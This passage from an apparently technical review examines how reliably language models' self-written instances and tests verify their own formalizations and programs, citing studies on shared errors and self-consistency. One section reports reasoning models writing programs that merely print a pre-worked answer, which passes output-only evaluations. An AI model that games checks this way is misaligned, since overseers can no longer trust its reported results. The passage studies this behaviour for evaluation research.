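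Larger suites were worse. When Chen, Tao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for more tests per problem, the results for HumanEval were:

| Tests per problem | Correct outputs | Suites with every output correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.8% | 59.2% |
| 15 | 88.9% | 52.4% |
| 20 | 86.0% | 48.2% |

More tests mean more chances for an error, but the accuracy of each test also fell, which the researchers attribute to harder edge cases. If ten of the twenty tests were as accurate as those in the smaller suites, the other ten were right only about 82% of the time. Asking for more instances can therefore lower their average quality, an effect that the simple formula for repeated passes leaves out.

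The tests that expose errors can also be the hardest to label. In an example from *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025), a program meant to find the next palindrome after a number works only for multiples of 10. It correctly returns 121 for the input 120, but gives a wrong answer for 123, where the next palindrome is 131.

The researchers asked models for tests in two ways. One prompt gave only the task description and asked for any valid test. The other also included a faulty program and asked for a test that it would fail. With the second prompt, Qwen2.5 7B's share of inputs that exposed a fault rose from 26% to 40%, but its share of correct outputs fell from 57% to 41%. GPT-4o's share of fault-exposing inputs rose from 24% to 55% with no loss of accuracy, but only a third of its tests both exposed a fault and had the correct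 output. The problems were deliberately chosen to be difficult, but GPT-4o could see the faulty program, unlike a model that writes instances from the rule alone.

Error rates for generated tests vary widely. *DeCon* (2025) reports that four models got 62.4% of the expected results wrong in their tests for HumanEval. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) reports that wrong expected results caused only 623 of 14,320 generated tests to fail, or about 4%, but it judged the tests against an existing program. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, still lists producing correct expected results as a central challenge.

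An instance of a rule such as the one about enrolment needs only the label "allowed" or "forbidden", so it should be easier to get right than a program's output. But an instance of a program's specification can be as hard to get right as the output. If the program should sort the numbers at every third position of a list, a positive instance has to include the correctly sorted list. A negative instance is easy, since nearly any other list will do.

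General properties can be easier to check than particular answers. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) proposes testing programs against these properties because models find it hard to predict exact outputs. For example, it is easier to require that a list be in ascending order than to sort a long list by hand.

### Strings and the programs that check them

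In a study of requirements on text, rules were clearly easier to get right than instances. Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation*, collected requirements for twelve kinds of text, including email addresses, ISBNs and palindromes. They combined the requirements and their negations into 340 sets. Each model had to write a string that met every requirement in a set, or report that none existed.

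For each requirement, the models also wrote a *checker* that accepts or rejects a string. The researchers tested every checker on five strings that met the requirement and five that didn't.

| Model | Python checkers correct on all ten samples | Satisfiable sets for which the model wrote a correct string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 66.4% |
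| Llama 3.1 8B | 98–100% | 25.8% |

One rule requires an email address to contain exactly one "@". In Python, the checker is a single expression, `s.count("@") == 1`, and the computer does the counting. A model that writes an example address has to keep track of the characters itself.

The comparison somewhat favors the checkers, because each string had to meet several requirements at once and because ten samples can miss a mistake in a checker. If a string met each of three requirements 92% of the time, independently, it would meet all three 78% of the time, which is about GPT-4o's score on strings. But even 92% would be below the checkers' score.

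The advantage disappeared when the models wrote checkers in a solver's language. In that language, "exactly one @" has to be written as a statement that the string contains an "@" and does not match a pattern with two. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got somewhat more than 75% of these checkers right on all ten samples, and Llama got less than 20%. So whether a rule is harder to get right than its instances can depend on the language the model has to write the rule in.

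Models also wrote instances for sets of constraints that no string can satisfy. For example, no email address can have exactly one "@", end with a full stop, and have no full stop after the "@". GPT-4o recognized only 28 of the 57 impossible sets and offered a string for the others. The same could happen when a prompt asks for a negative instance that breaks one rule and obeys all the others, since such an instance may not exist.

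### Definitions without understanding

A model may be able to state a rule but unable to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the Shakespearean sonnet and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that required writing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were shown, compared with the half they would get wrong by guessing.

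In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't. To measure such contradictions, the researchers had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then classify it in a separate query. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so only about 1.5% of the time. Agreement did not guarantee accuracy, since DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with itself only 2% of the time but failed 39% of the writing tasks.

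This is the most direct evidence against the premise, but it has limits. Textbooks define all of these concepts, so a model can repeat a definition it has seen many times. It has to work out a formula for a university's own enrolment rule. Writing a sonnet is also much harder than stating that Ben takes Logic. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Where the premise holds

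The premise is most plausible for rules about who may or must be related to whom, such as those about enrolment and repairs. Only the rule needs a quantifier, and anyone who understands the words can label an instance without calculating anything. Rules that involve counting, such as "Xena and exactly three other technicians repair radios", are a little harder because a negative instance has to specify whether each of the other technicians repairs radios.

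The premise that instances are easier to get right than rules is weak for rules about pay, sorting or the spelling of a string, if the model has to work out the result itself. A program could do the calculation, but if the model writes that program, it is formalizing the rule a second time and can repeat its mistake.

When a rule contains an ambiguous word, an instance is no easier to get right than a formula. If the word is "colleague", for example, GPT-5 still has to decide who counts as one, even though an instance has no quantifier.

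## Wrong formalizations that passed

GPT-3.5's programs passed semantic self-verification on about 121 questions, and five of their answers were wrong, one on PrOntoQA and four on ProofWriter. Raza and Milic-Frayling attribute two of the errors to having too few instances, one to a mistake that appeared in both the program and its instances, and two to constraints that the puzzles didn't contain. They found these cases only because the answers were wrong.

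### Gary, who is nice and therefore kind

In one puzzle, GPT-3.5 used a single predicate, is_kind, for both "Gary is nice" and "Gary is kind", so its formula for "Gary is nice" was Kind(Gary). The obvious positive and negative instances are that Gary is nice and that he isn't. Instances have to use the program's own predicates, so in code these become Kind(Gary) and ¬Kind(Gary). The solver returns SAT for the first and UNSAT for the second, as required, so the wrong formula passes.

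Raza and Milic-Frayling point out that the instance "Gary is nice but not kind" could have exposed the error. If it is used as a positive instance of "Gary is nice", the code has only one predicate available and becomes Kind(Gary) ∧ ¬Kind(Gary), a contradiction, so the solver returns UNSAT instead of SAT. If the model writes "NONE" because it can't express the instance, the program should also fail, since the researchers treat a missing positive instance as a failed check. However, the same sentence is also a natural negative instance of "Gary is kind". In that case the contradiction produces the required UNSAT, and the merged predicate passes.

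The check relies on a wrong formalization conflicting with at least one instance, and here none did. The case also casts doubt on the assumption that errors in the formula and the instances are independent. The model wrote the instances without seeing the formula, but both depended on the same faulty vocabulary, so the correct sentence "Gary is not nice" became incorrect code.

### Rules with an "if"

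Writing more instances doesn't help if they all test the same part of a rule. In Raza and Milic-Frayling's sample of failed checks, some of the wrong formulas failed almost by chance. In a puzzle about parking spaces, one rule is that if Young has a higher-numbered space than Souza, then Young has space 2. One of the model's formulas gave Young space 2 whether or not the condition held. Another required Young to have both space 2 and a higher-numbered space than Souza.

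| Spaces | The rule | "Young has space 2" | "Young has space 2 and is above Souza" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souza 1, Young 2 | allows | allows | allows |
| Souza 1, Young 3 | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Souza 4, Young 2 | allows | allows | forbids |
| Souza 4, Young 3 | allows | forbids | forbids |

Both wrong formulas pass the top two rows, which are the obvious pair of instances. The programs failed the check only because the model didn't produce a positive instance. The bottom row would have shown that both formulas are wrong, because the "if" part is false there and so the rule requires nothing.

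In the sample, the model turned five conditional rules into unconditional requirements. A correct instance exposed the error in only one. In the other four, the instance was missing or faulty, and the wrong formula could have passed if the instance had been correct.

The prompt may encourage this. For the rule "Each dumpus is a vumpus", its sample instances are a creature that is both and one that is a dumpus but not a vumpus. A formula stating that every creature is a vumpus passes both. None of the prompt's samples for such rules includes a creature to which the rule doesn't apply. Adding a third instance of that kind would be an easy improvement, especially for PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, which contain many conditional rules.

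### The same negation twice

GPT-3.5 translated "Fiona is quiet" as ¬Quiet(Fiona) in the program and made the same mistake in the instance. Raza and Milic-Frayling call this "a rather confusingly trivial error" and offer no explanation. This is the only case they found where the program and the instance were wrong in the same way.

Any correct instance would have exposed the wrong formula, ¬Quiet(Fiona). With this formula, the solver returns UNSAT for the positive instance Quiet(Fiona) and SAT for the negative instance ¬Quiet(Fiona), the opposite of what the check requires. The sentence is clear, so generating the instances again would probably have produced correct ones.

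The errors were not independent, and there is less reason to expect independence for this kind of rule. "Fiona is quiet" is about one person, so the formula and its positive instance are the same expression. The model translates the same short sentence twice instead of translating a general rule and then a concrete case. Facts like this make up much of ProofWriter. One puzzle in the paper's appendix has 14 of them and seven general rules.

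### Constraints that nobody asked for

Two wrong answers passed because GPT-3.5 added constraints of its own. Raza and Milic-Frayling don't quote them, but the repair-shop puzzle shows how this can happen. Suppose the program contains the comment "Xena repairs only radios", which isn't in the puzzle, and a formula that encodes it. The model writes its instances from the comment. In the positive instance, Xena repairs only radios, and in the negative one, she also repairs televisions. Both give the expected result, so the wrong formula passes.

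Here the formula faithfully translates the sentence in the comment, but that sentence states a rule that doesn't exist. The instances are correct for the sentence, they would expose a wrong translation of it, and no error in them matches an error in the formula. Every premise of the argument for the check can therefore be true even though the formula is wrong.

A missing constraint also goes undetected, because it has no comment. In the repair-shop puzzle, requiring a single answer would catch both mistakes. The program accepts three of the five options without the rule about Wim, and none with the invented rule about Xena. In ProofWriter, this requirement doesn't catch missing or invented rules as long as the program's rules are consistent, because the options are true, false and unknown, and any consistent set of rules gives exactly one of them.

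To expose such errors, the model would have to write instances from the puzzle itself and test them against the whole program. Here is a negative instance for the missing rule:

- Stacy, Wim and Xena repair only radios.
- Urma and Yolanda repair televisions and VCRs.
- Zane repairs all three types.

This instance breaks the rule that Wim repairs nothing Stacy repairs, but obeys every other rule. A complete program returns UNSAT on it, while a program missing that rule returns SAT. To expose the invented rule, the model would have to generate a positive instance, such as a full solution to the puzzle in which Xena repairs both radios and televisions.

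Some of the failed checks suggest that instances written for the whole puzzle can reveal that the program is missing a rule. In one puzzle, the introduction states that a reading club will select five or six works out of nine, but the program had no formula for that limit. The model, which could read the introduction, still wrote a negative instance in which the club selects all nine, and the program failed the check by accepting it. However, a model that overlooks a rule when writing the program may overlook it again when writing the instances.

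### Who counts as a colleague

In all three runs of Cunha and Macedo's experiment, GPT-5 misread "colleagues" in the rule "A professor cannot teach colleagues" as all other professors, not just those who teach a course together. It therefore generated wrong instances. The study did not find a wrong formalization that passed, but one with the same misreading would have passed these instances, and the correct formalization would have failed them.

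Suppose Cara, who is both a professor and a student, teaches Algebra alone and takes Logic, which Eva teaches alone. On GPT-5's reading, Eva is teaching a colleague, so this scenario is a negative instance. A formula based on that reading forbids the scenario and passes the test. Cara and Eva don't teach any course together, so the reference formalization allows the scenario and fails the test.

The positive instances can't correct this, because both formulas accept them. Cara's situation would distinguish the formulas if the model labelled it positive, but all three runs suggest that GPT-5 would label it negative. Shared errors like this limit how much confidence passed instances can provide, however many there are. The assumption that errors are independent fails completely for this rule.

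The word is ambiguous for people too. Cunha and Macedo report that many of their students at first read it as GPT-5 did, and the rule had 312 distinct wrong formalizations, more than any other in the exercise. They argue for the narrower reading from earlier rules in the same exercise: every course has a teacher, only professors teach, and professors can't teach themselves. If Cara couldn't take a course from any other professor, she couldn't take any course, even though the exercise lets professors be students. GPT-5 used the broad reading even though its prompt included those earlier rules. A solver could have derived from that reading that no professor can enrol, and a person would probably have recognized this as a mistake.

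### When wrong programs outvote right ones

CodeT reports cases in which wrong programs ranked first. One HumanEval problem is to write a function that sorts a list in ascending order if the "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The sum is meant to include only the first and last values, but CodeT's top-ranked programs, generated by code-cushman-001, added up the whole list.

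For the list [2, 1, 3], the first and last values add up to 5, so the correct result is [1, 2, 3]. The wrong programs add up the whole list, which gives 6, so they return [3, 2, 1]. The list [2, 4, 3] doesn't reveal the error because both sums, 5 and 9, are odd.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe two other problems on which CodeT ranked wrong programs first:

| Task | Mistake | Wrong programs | Tests they passed | Correct programs | Tests they passed |
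|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list by the rule above | Add up the whole list | 4 | 138 | 3 | 158 |
| Decide whether a string's length is a prime number | Treat 1 as prime | 20 | 205 | 9 | 222 |
| Find the smallest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list | Misunderstand the problem | 16 | 102 | 7 | 96 |

In the sorting problem, the tests favoured the correct reading. At least 20 tests accepted the correct programs and rejected the wrong ones, but the wrong programs won because they outnumbered the correct ones by one. CodeT's score, which uses the square root of the number of programs, was 276 for the wrong programs and 274 for the correct ones. In the prime number problem, the model also wrote tests that expose the mistake, but the larger number of wrong programs outweighed them.

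An instance check requires a program to pass every test, so one correct test with the list [2, 1, 3] would have been enough to reject the programs that add up the whole list. But it would also have rejected the correct programs. If Code-cushman-001 wrote its average of about 411 tests for this problem, the correct programs passed fewer than half of them.

In the third problem, more of the model's tests agreed with the wrong programs than with the correct ones. For the list [−1, −2], the smallest sum is −3, but the wrong program shown in the paper returns −2. Like most of CodeT's failures, this one came from a misunderstanding that affected both the programs and the tests.

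### The right result for the wrong reason

Formula C bars professors from taking courses, so it forbids Ben, a professor, from taking Logic. The rule also forbids this, but because Ben isn't a student. The results match, so the wrong formula passes even though the instance is correct.

*LLM-ARC* (Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues, 2024) presents a system in which a model writes a logic program together with tests of what should follow from it. The paper warns that even if every test passes, the tests may not capture the intended meaning, or the program may reach the expected conclusion through unintended reasoning. It doesn't give examples or report how often this happens.

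A wrong formalization can pass because another rule in the program produces the expected result. Semantic self-verification prevents other constraints from causing this by testing each constraint separately, but it includes the definitions in every test. Suppose the definitions wrongly allow each technician to repair only one type of machine, and the negative instance is that Stacy repairs radios and televisions while Yolanda repairs televisions. The definitions already make this impossible, so the solver returns UNSAT and the test passes for any constraint formula, even one that is always true.

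Cunha and Macedo guard against this by running each instance without the rule first. If the solver already returns UNSAT, the instance describes an impossible situation and can't test anything. Of the 248 syntactically valid instances that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, 28 were impossible, for example because the model didn't specify how many elements of some type there could be. Any negative instances among them would have passed against every formula. Raza and Milic-Frayling's algorithm doesn't include this check, though it would take only one more solver call for each negative instance.

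Kalyanpur and colleagues' solver can also produce a minimal set of rules that leads to a conclusion, and each of their tests names the rules it is supposed to exercise. Comparing that set with the named rules would show when a different rule led to the conclusion. The researchers suggest training a separate critic, with human feedback, to judge the tests and the steps of each proof. They had originally planned one but dropped it when using the solver directly greatly improved results.

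None of these safeguards would detect the mistake in Formula C, because Ben's situation is possible and the result comes from the formula being tested. The mistake would be found only if an instance included someone who is both a professor and a student, or someone who is neither, or if a person read the formula.

### Programs that print an answer

Reasoning models often solve a problem in words before they write the program that is supposed to solve it. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three such models to formalize scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks. In 85% of the attempts, the model tried out or ruled out parts of the solution in its written reasoning, despite instructions to leave that to the program.

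Most of the programs computed the answer again, but 47 of the 1,791 that ran only printed an answer the model had already worked out. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote 40 of these, all in Python for a task about planning a series of meetings. Hard-coded answers were rare outside that combination of model, task and language.

An evaluation that checks only the output can't distinguish these programs from real ones. All 26 that printed a correct answer passed. Another 19 printed a wrong answer, and nothing in those programs could have corrected it.

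An instance check might also miss mistakes in the code that prints the answer. In semantic self-verification, the instances test only the formulas for the constraints. A program with no constraints should fail because it doesn't follow the prescribed layout. But suppose a program has a correct formula for every constraint of the repair-shop puzzle and then prints "B" without running the solver. It would pass all twelve instance tests and return exactly one answer. A strict enough layout test might reject it, but additional instances would not. The system could prevent this by running the solver on the tested formulas itself, instead of relying on the answer the program prints.

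Another 88 programs computed an answer but had some of the model's own decisions hard-coded. An instance check is more likely to catch these. If the model concluded in its reasoning that Urma repairs radios and televisions and put that in the definitions, then checking the rule that she repairs exactly two types against the positive instance "Urma repairs radios and VCRs" returns UNSAT. If the model instead wrote the same statement as a separate constraint with its own comment, it can pass like any other invented rule.

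Running a program on several inputs would quickly expose a hard-coded answer, but each program in the study was for a single problem. Amonkar and colleagues created the equivalent of new inputs by replacing the names, times and places in the scheduling problems with placeholders. The program received the real values only when it ran, so the model had no answer to copy. The models did 97% less solving in words, and accuracy didn't fall. Warning the models not to solve the problem themselves cut the number of hard-coded programs from GPT-OSS from 40 to one or none, depending on the wording.

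A program can also repeat the model's mistake without copying it. In 84 cases, the model reasoned its way to a wrong answer, but its program searched for a solution independently. About a third of those programs gave a correct answer, and 37 gave the same wrong answer as the reasoning. Some of these may have copied part of that answer without the study's automated judge detecting it. Otherwise, the model probably misunderstood the problem once and built that misunderstanding into both the reasoning and the program.

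## How often a model's errors coincide

The instance check relies on a model seldom making the same mistake in a formula and in its instances. Software engineers relied on a similar assumption long before language models existed, namely that separately written programs seldom fail in the same way. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and accepts the majority's output. Some engineers also proposed testing with two versions, by running both on many inputs and treating an output as correct whenever the two agreed.

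### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, without discussing it with the others. The program receives up to 100 radar points, evaluates 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

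Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at both universities made the same mistakes. One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Knight and Leveson don't blame these faults on the specification, which they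 had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

People who work separately can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a programmer's version fails on input x. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, the chance that two programs fail together would equal the first term alone, the square of the average failure rate. The second term, the variance, is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but in this example they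 do so on one in 10,000.

Confusingly worded rules have the same effect in an instance check, although the errors must also match for a wrong formula to pass.

Knight and Leveson suggest another reason so many of the faults were shared. Compilers and tests may catch random slips more easily than widespread misunderstandings, so shared faults are more likely to survive testing. An instance check would filter a model's errors in the same way.

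### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five AI coding systems running 23 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 preliminary tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. Yet the 48 programs produced 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

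Using a different company's system or a different programming language often did not change which inputs a program failed on. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, although a much smaller one would cover them. A few other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles.

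Agreement was still useful. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Within each of the three languages, two or more programs also failed together on 419 inputs. Voting probably removed mistakes that only one member of a group had made, but had no effect when two members had made the same geometric mistake.

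These experiments compare programs with other programs. The argument for the instance check is that writing a formula and describing a particular situation are different tasks, so errors in them should coincide less often than errors in two programs. Comparing a model's programs with its own tests is closer to the instance check.

### Programs that pass their own model's tests

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Coding Triangle*, using 200 problems from the programming-contest site AtCoder. They ran each model's programs on the official tests and on two kinds of tests from the same model. For one kind, the model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs. For the other, it wrote only the inputs, and a correct program calculated the outputs.

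When the model wrote the test inputs and a correct program supplied the expected outputs, the pass rate was up to 5 percentage points higher than on the official tests. When the model wrote the expected outputs too, the pass rate was up to 40 points higher. Models' programs also passed the models' own tests on some of the hardest problems, for which none of the programs passed the official tests.

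Shared errors could explain the larger gap, since a model that misunderstands a problem may predict the same wrong output that its program produces. But a model that has to work out each output itself will probably also choose shorter and easier inputs, on which even a faulty program is often right. When describing this comparison, the researchers don't say whether they first discarded tests with wrong outputs, a common practice they mention elsewhere. If they did, easy inputs would account for the entire gap. The 40-point figure therefore shows how misleading a model's own tests can be, but not how much shared errors contribute.

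The models' programs failed some of the tests the models wrote, so the tests caught some mistakes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can usefully check its programs this way.

They also measured how similar the faulty programs were. They recorded +1 for each test a program passed and −1 for each it failed, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists. For two programs that agree on a share q of the tests, this is

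similarity = 2q − 1

Most pairs of model-written programs scored above 0.8, which means they agreed on more than 90% of the tests. Programs from the same model were the most alike, and programs submitted by people varied far more.

Two programs can have a high agreement score without sharing an error. If each fails a different 5% of the tests, they still agree on 90%. The lower scores for programs written by people are better evidence that models tend to repeat one another's mistakes, although people's programs may also have scored lower because they failed more tests.

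### When the model sees incorrect code

Raza and Milic-Frayling leave the formula out of the prompt when they ask for instances. A study of program tests supports that decision. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, asked 11 models to write tests for problems from three collections, with different information in the prompt. They counted a test as accurate if a known correct program passed it. The results, averaged over the three collections, were:

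| Information in the prompt | Accurate tests |
|---|---|
| Task description | 72.4% |
| Task description and correct code | 73.9% |
| Task description and incorrect code | 47.1% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% |
| Incorrect code only | 47.0% |

Accuracy was barely higher with correct code than with the description alone, but incorrect code lowered it by 25 points. When the code was incorrect, adding the description made almost no difference, so the models seem to have relied more on the code than on the description. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be better at detecting conflicts between code and description.

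Some of the tests repeated the code's mistakes. When the models were given only incorrect code, 34.8% of their tests accepted the faulty program, compared with 26.3% when they were given only correct code. A faulty program gives the right result for many inputs, so even a correct test can accept it.

Copying explains only some of the wrong tests. In the runs with only incorrect code, 53% of the tests were wrong, but at most 34.8% matched the faulty program, so at least 18% disagreed with both the correct program and the faulty one. In an instance check, errors like these would usually make the wrong formula fail.

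Huang and colleagues also compared the effect of a model's own code with that of code from another source. On average, test accuracy was 17.1 points lower with incorrect code than with correct code if the code came from another source, but only 8.5 points lower if the model had written it. The results varied widely between models. On HumanEval, for instance, GPT-4's test accuracy was 16.1 points lower with its own incorrect code than with correct code, but slightly higher with incorrect code from another source.

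The comparison measures only the additional harm from seeing incorrect code, so a small drop doesn't show that a model's errors in code and tests are mostly independent. A model that misunderstands a problem may write the same wrong tests whether or not it sees its program. The drop would be small if the errors were unrelated, but also if the model would have made nearly all of them without seeing the code.

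### Generating an example and then judging it

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models apply a concept the same way when they write something and when they evaluate it. The study covered ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and 491 concepts from general, medical and financial benchmarks. A concept could be a rule, a category or a principle, such as Bayes' rule or the sunk cost fallacy.

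Two of the study's twelve tests resemble writing positive and negative instances. In one, the model writes an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classifies the text as a valid or invalid example. In the other, it writes an invalid example and classifies that text as valid or invalid. The prompt's sample invalid example for "second cousin" is a woman who calls her mother's sister her second cousin.

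Since a model could agree with itself by guessing, the researchers corrected for chance:

corrected agreement = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p is the observed rate of agreement and p₀ is the rate expected from guessing, which is ½ for a yes-or-no question. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative score means agreement worse than chance.

| Model | Valid examples | Invalid examples |
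|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Mistral Large | 0.64 | −0.44 |
| All ten models | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Before the correction, the models confirmed 94% of their valid examples and 83% of their invalid ones. When a model contradicts itself, either the example or the later judgement is wrong, so models seem to make more errors on invalid examples. Nearly all of GPT-5's mislabelled instances for Alloy were also negative.

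These scores may be too high because some models tend to answer "yes". In both tests, "yes" counted as agreement, so a model that always said "yes" would get a perfect score. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't separated this tendency from genuine consistency. A solver doesn't have this bias, which is one advantage of the instance check over asking the model whether its formula and instances agree.

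### Consistency and medical mistakes

Agreement between a model's answers is useful only if it correlates with being right. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested this on 215 medical mistakes that AI models had made and physicians had confirmed. In one, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness, and the model focuses on anxiety before giving urgent safety advice. For each of 49 medical concepts, the researchers calculated the share of related mistakes that a model repeated and compared it with the model's average score on the twelve consistency tests for that concept.

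More consistent models repeated *more* of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on a medical exam. The statistical model was

logit(Y) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C

where Y is the expected share of mistakes repeated, A is exam accuracy, C is consistency, and logit(Y) is the logarithm of the odds Y/(1 − Y). The estimate of β₂ was 1.116. If consistency is higher by 0.2, roughly one standard deviation in this data, the odds of repeating a mistake are therefore about 25% higher, since e^(0.2 × 1.116) ≈ 1.25.

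This link holds between models but disappears within each model. Across concepts for the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147, with a standard error of 0.334, so a model was not noticeably more likely to repeat mistakes about the concepts it applied most consistently. The comparison between models also rests on only about nine models, even though the data include 440 combinations of model and concept.

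Much of the link also depends on one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then has to recognize that the reasoning is incomplete. Without that test, the coefficient falls from 1.116 to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant if the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same model (p = 0.24).

The study is also observational, so something else, such as a tendency to agree, could make a model both more consistent and more prone to these mistakes. "Yes" counted as the consistent answer in ten of the twelve tests, and a model that readily agrees might also accept a patient's own explanation of a symptom too easily.

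The results show that a more self-consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate, though they don't show that consistency causes mistakes. The model whose formulas most often agree with its instances may therefore not be the best choice for an instance check.

### Different models, same wrong answers

Studies of different models also find that errors coincide far more often than by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Whenever two models were both wrong, it checked whether they had chosen the same option.

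| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. On HELM, the study's regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and two good models both choose the right answer, they count as sharing an error.

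Shared errors matter in any check that treats one model's answers as the truth. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes.

More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that models which answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. It attributes many of these errors to wrong options that look right. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

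Errors can also coincide because of how researchers collect the answers. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined whether a model tends to get certain groups of questions right or wrong together. Ali detected no such pattern within a single model when drawing each answer independently, but did detect one when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same sample answers in the prompt. This suggests using separate runs, with different samples, for the formula and the instances in an instance check.

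### The rate that nobody can read off these results

How much an instance check can prove depends on *s*, the share of wrong formalizations whose error also appears in the instances. None of the percentages above can simply be used as *s*. A measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) helps to show why. Each model answers a question five times, and pairing every answer from one model with every answer from another gives 25 pairs. The measure is the number of pairs with the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one answer is wrong.

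Suppose model A gives a certain wrong answer in three of its five runs and model B gives the same wrong answer in two, and all their other answers are right. Both are wrong in 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, both are right in another 2 × 3 = 6, and only one is wrong in the remaining 13. The same results then give three very different rates:

| Pairs counted | Share with the same wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Both answers are wrong | 6 of 6, or 100% |
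| At least one answer is wrong | 6 of 19, or 32% |
| Model A's answer is wrong | 6 of 15, or 40% |

Kim and colleagues use the first rate, which leaves out every case where one model's correct answer could expose the other's mistake. The third rate corresponds to *s* if a model's formula replaces model A's answer and the same model's instances replace model B's.

GPT-4's perfect precision on the law-school questions doesn't establish how often errors coincide either. After the label corrections, about 63 of its answers were wrong and none of them passed, while about 30% of its correct answers did. Suppose that a tenth of the wrong answers came from errors shared with the instances, and that these passed as often as correct answers. The chance that none of the 63 would pass is then (1 − 0.1 × 0.3)⁶³, or about 15%, so the result is compatible with a value of *s* that would seriously limit the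 check. Requiring a program to return exactly one answer may also have stopped some shared errors that the instances missed.

These studies do not measure *s* for instance checks with current models. To measure it, researchers could have a model formalize rules that already have reference formalizations and write the instances in separate runs. For each wrong formula that passed the check, they would then need to determine whether an instance contained the same error or whether the instances were correct but didn't test the faulty part. Alloy4Fun's exercises would be suitable, since Cunha and Macedo have already compared GPT-5's instances for 43 of its rules with the references. The experiment would still need GPT-5's own formalizations of those rules.

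## Repair, selection and training with the check

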